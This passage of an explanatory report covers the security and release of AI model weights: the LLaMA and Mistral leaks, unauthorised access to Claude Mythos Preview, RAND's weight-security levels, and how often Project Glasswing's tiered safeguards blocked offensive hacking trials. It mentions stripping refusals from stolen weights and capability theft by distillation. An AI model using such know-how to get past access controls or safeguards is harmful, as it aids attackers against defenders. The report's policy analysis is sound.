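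The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A model as large as K3.1 Pro is probably covered if its developer offers it in the EU. Developers of other free and open-source general-purpose models are excused from some paperwork, such as supplying technical documentation to companies that build on the model.

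Even then, the Act does not ban open release. A regulator that objects after publication can act only against the company and its official services.

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to organisations that offer services to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, and all providers are responsible for the content their services produce. The rules do not cover organisations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. They therefore mainly regulate what chatbots tell people in China, and do much less to regulate what people abroad do with a downloaded model.

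## Leaked weights and models withheld from the public

Developers normally decide whether to publish a model's weights. In March 2023, however, somebody posted a link to the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could soon download them. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair software flaws before attackers exploited them.

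### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers approved case by case. CyberScoop reports that after a link to the weights appeared online, copies spread quickly through torrents, which share files directly between users' computers. Somebody proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's project page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. There is no sign that anyone broke into Meta's systems, so the files more likely came from an approved researcher or somebody who knew one.

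Meta said it shared models like LLaMA so that researchers could help evaluate them. It kept publishing weights after the leak. In July 2023 it released a successor, Llama 2, which almost anyone could download and use.

In June 2023 US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that the model was freely available. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Hawley's office, says Meta's vetting and safeguards appeared minimal. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reports that some experts saw the letter as a danger to open-source AI.

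The senators feared that people would use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. Nobody appears to have publicly traced a major cyberattack to the leaked copy. This is weak evidence of what would happen after a leak today, because LLaMA was bad at hacking by later standards. Even GPT-4, a stronger model, solved only about 5% of the challenges in the original NYU CTF Bench study.

The Mistral leak began in late January 2024, when a user called Miqu Dev uploaded an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms 'leak' of new open source AI model* reports that it used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French company. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model. The copy was quantised, meaning compressed by storing its weights less precisely. It also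 had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a copy.

Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* (2024) notes that Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader might credit Mistral, and did not demand the model's removal. Mistral had little to lose from the leak, since it had retrained the model from Llama 2 and had already moved on to better ones.

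Mistral's model leaked through a customer, and LLaMA probably leaked through a researcher, so weights shared with trusted recipients can leak even if nobody hacks the developer. A developer can avoid that risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting the recipients send requests to the model.

### Reported leaks in 2025 and 2026

No leading developer appears to have confirmed a leak or theft of its weights in 2025 or 2026, though some headlines suggest otherwise. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning* reports that a misconfigured publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal documents. Some of them described an unreleased model, but the article does not report that the model itself leaked.

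In April 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said that a group had got into Claude Mythos Preview, reportedly by guessing where it was located. Although the headline says "leaked", the group had unauthorised access to the model, not its weights, and Anthropic could still cut off that access.

Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a method called distillation. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that three US agencies accused China-based AI companies of distilling American models. Competitors still have to train their own models, and the original developer may notice the unusual requests.

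The absence of a confirmed theft is only slightly reassuring. People noticed the LLaMA and Mistral leaks because somebody posted the files in public. A government that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might never find out.

### How a leak differs from an open release

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it trained copies to be as dangerous as possible and measured the result. Weights can leak before anyone has run such a test, or before the developer has acted on the results. The leaked version may also be one that the developer meant only for internal use.

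Leaked models may also lack documentation. Meta had prepared LLaMA for outside researchers, but the people who downloaded Mistral's model from Hugging Face did not know for certain who had made it until Mensch confirmed it, so they were unlikely to know how it had been trained or tested.

Users of a leaked model also face legal uncertainty. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how researchers at Stanford University built a model called Alpaca from LLaMA but held back its weights while they talked to Meta. The article notes that bad actors would ignore the terms that careful researchers respect. A leak can therefore help bad actors most. An official release with a clear licence lets hospitals and universities use the model too.

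A leak is as permanent as a release. A developer can ask large websites to remove a leaked model, which makes it harder to find, but this will hardly stop a determined attacker.

### Whether a leak justifies an official release

Once anyone can download a leaked model, publishing the same weights officially adds little to what attackers can do. But it gives honest users legal access and lets the developer add documentation and correct mistakes. This is a good argument for releasing a model like LLaMA, which had already spread widely and was not very dangerous.

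The argument for officially releasing leaked weights is weaker when the model is dangerous. After an official release, the model would be easier to download, users could get technical help, and companies would offer to run it for a fee, so more people could misuse it. If a spy agency had stolen the weights and kept them to itself, publication would also make them available to criminals.

The leak of one model does not justify releasing the next. Llama 2 was a new model, so Meta had to judge its risks separately, even though LLaMA had already leaked. If developers treated each leak as permission to publish, an employee or customer who wanted open weights could force the next release by leaking the current model.

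### How well developers protect their weights

RAND, which ran the trial of AI help for novice attackers, also wrote a widely used scale for the security of model weights. It has five levels, each meant to resist more capable attackers than the one below. At level 3, a developer can keep out criminal syndicates and other groups without state backing, but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to defend against state-backed attackers.

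Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report that both companies were at or just below level 3 in December 2026. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating, because outsiders cannot see most of a company's defences.

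However, Anthropic's own account is similar. In an August risk report, it described sophisticated insiders and governments using chains of unknown flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer could resist such attackers. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at both companies, said that even level 3 was well below what was needed against a country like China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and should be required to.

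Weak security also reduces the benefit of withholding a model. A restricted release keeps the model from ordinary criminals, but a state that steals the weights can remove the model's refusals and use it without the developer monitoring its requests.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme for restricted access to Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) puts the number of initial partners at about 50. The Chinese news report *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (量子位, 2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia among them. Anthropic also promised $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations for open-source security.

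The partners could search their own code, while Anthropic searched open-source projects and reported what it found. Anthropic later let about 150 more organisations join. In October it merged Glasswing with another programme for security professionals and divided access into three tiers (Todd, 2026, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). The table includes the results Anthropic reported on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of whole attacks.

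| Access | Who can get it | Permitted work | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | Ordinary use, with full safeguards | Safeguards blocked every trial at the first request |
| Defense | Infrastructure operators of any size, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers and some individual researchers | Responding to incidents, studying malware, checking flaws | Safeguards blocked 46 of 50 trials |
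| Red Team | Organisations only, after a review lasting weeks | Authorised penetration tests as well | Safeguards blocked none; the model completed 34 of 50 |
| Specialized | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids; existing Glasswing members | The widest range, with the fewest blocks | Not given |

The Red Team result matched the model's success rate with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some destructive actions in that tier, such as deploying ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. For other actions, safety depends on Anthropic choosing its customers well and noticing if one of them, or someone with a stolen login, misuses the model. All members must let Anthropic keep their data for monitoring, though it plans an option without this requirement.

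The report of unauthorised access came about two weeks after Glasswing's launch. Vetting partners does not help if somebody else can gain access to the model. Adding members to help more defenders also makes the model harder to secure, because there are more accounts to protect.

### How many flaws defenders fixed

Anthropic says that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, including more than 33,000 that they rated high or critical. The figure comes from a survey of some partners, fewer than half of which disclosed how many flaws they had fixed. A company like Microsoft may have fixed many without telling anyone. The survey therefore shows that the model was useful for finding flaws, but not how much safer the partners' software became.

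More is public about open-source software, because Anthropic publishes a ledger of its reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical analysis by a security company, counted 37,966 findings by 2 November, of which only 7,349 had reached the ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 1,654 of these were duplicates and that Anthropic had withdrawn 419, which left 5,276. The ledger marked 217 of those as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report 193.

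Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard and found more than 217 fixes on the dashboard. The dashboard's count includes 629 flaws for which maintainers had published a fix, whether or not they had replied to Anthropic's report.

| Repairs counted | Compared with | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked fixed | All 37,966 findings, most of them unchecked | 0.6% |
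| 217 marked fixed | The 5,083 marked fixed or reported to maintainers | 4.3% |
| 629 with a published fix | The 5,087 reported, by Anthropic's count | 12.4% |

The last row is the best measure of repair, because a maintainer cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported, and a published fix protects users even if the ledger doesn't mark it. But 12.4% is still low, partly because many reports were new. The number of valid ledger entries had more than doubled since early September, so over half were less than two months old. Their newness doesn't explain everything, because the ledger gained only 15 fixes in that time and many of the older entries were also still open.

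Checking is slow too. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company's staff and outside companies had reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities the model had found. The new service offers maintainers free scans. Anthropic also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked to receive everything.

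This moved some of the checking to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that curl had published, 19 described no vulnerability, six were of low severity and nine still awaited a decision. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of its findings are real, but this covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms had checked, and it counts duplicates as real. The curl result comes from a single, carefully tested project, so neither result gives a reliable error rate for all the findings.

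Cornelißen runs a much smaller service that checks every finding before reporting it. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers fixed 80% of them. Cornelißen is comparing Anthropic's programme with his own service, and the projects may have been easier to deal with. Still, the result makes sense because a maintainer can act more quickly on a report that includes proof.

VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, also points out that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and questions whether the model's discoveries were as dangerous as Anthropic implied. But few attackers will exploit flaws that defenders find first and keep private, so low exploitation could mean either that Glasswing worked or that the flaws were unimportant. VulnCheck's criticism of the repairs is stronger.

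### How long a head start lasts

Mythos Preview became available to partners in April 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that the two models were in the same class of hacking ability. If so, the partners had a head start of about four months, which is at the lower end of the usual gap between open and closed models.

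Four months is not long for repairing software. Anthropic normally gave maintainers 90 days before publishing the details of a flaw. Even if it reported a flaw on the first day, a maintainer who took the full 90 days would leave users about a month to install the repair.

Other people may find the same flaw before it is repaired. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November. VulnCheck had warned that duplicates would increase if findings sat unrepaired. Some may be flaws that somebody else had already reported and fixed, but an attacker could also find the same flaws.

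In response, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the wait before disclosure to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the change takes effect in 2027. A shorter deadline is sensible when attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway. But if a project already has more reports than it can handle, attackers may learn the details before a fix exists. Anthropic could reduce this risk by sending fewer reports and including a tested fix with each.

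A fair criticism of restricted release is that it benefits few organisations directly. The first partners were mostly companies with large security teams, while small hospitals and town water utilities had to wait. This matters less for widely used software, because a hospital is protected once it installs Microsoft's fix for a flaw. It matters more for custom software written for the hospital, which no partner would have searched for flaws. The October tiers partly address the criticism by admitting hospitals and utilities of any size, but by then GLM-5.3 had been public for weeks.

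Restriction also gives one company a great deal of influence over who can defend themselves. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the Specialized tier. That may be reasonable for a model that can attack power grids, but an operator in another country may not want to depend on US approval.

The case for a head start is still stronger than the ledger suggests, because the ledger leaves out repairs that companies made to their own products. These companies can change their code without waiting for a volunteer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's own systems. The total does not show how serious the issues were, but it suggests that an organisation with enough staff and control of its software can make many repairs. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers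 would have had the same model from the first day, and defenders would have gained little.

The benefit depends on how people use the time. Releasing a model first to defenders who can repair widely used software, and paying people to check and install the repairs, would probably achieve more than giving access to another hundred organisations that only produce more findings.

### Anthropic's training delay in November 2026

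On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlines a possible law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for the most advanced systems. The essay followed one from September that called for slower AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

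The delay is mainly meant to make the weights more secure and to improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident prompted the delay.

Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead, but wants to slow down enough to build AI safely. Six weeks is a substantial delay for a company whose American rivals, by Amodei's estimate, are rarely more than a few months apart. But securing weights against a government takes much longer, especially if Anthropic starts at or below RAND's level 3. Amodei referred to a higher standard of security but didn't name a level, so outsiders will find it hard to judge in January whether the delay achieved its purpose.

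Better security for future model weights can do little about models that are already public, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. It will matter most if Anthropic's next model is clearly better at hacking than K3.1 Pro, because anyone who stole the weights would then have a stronger hacking tool than any open model.
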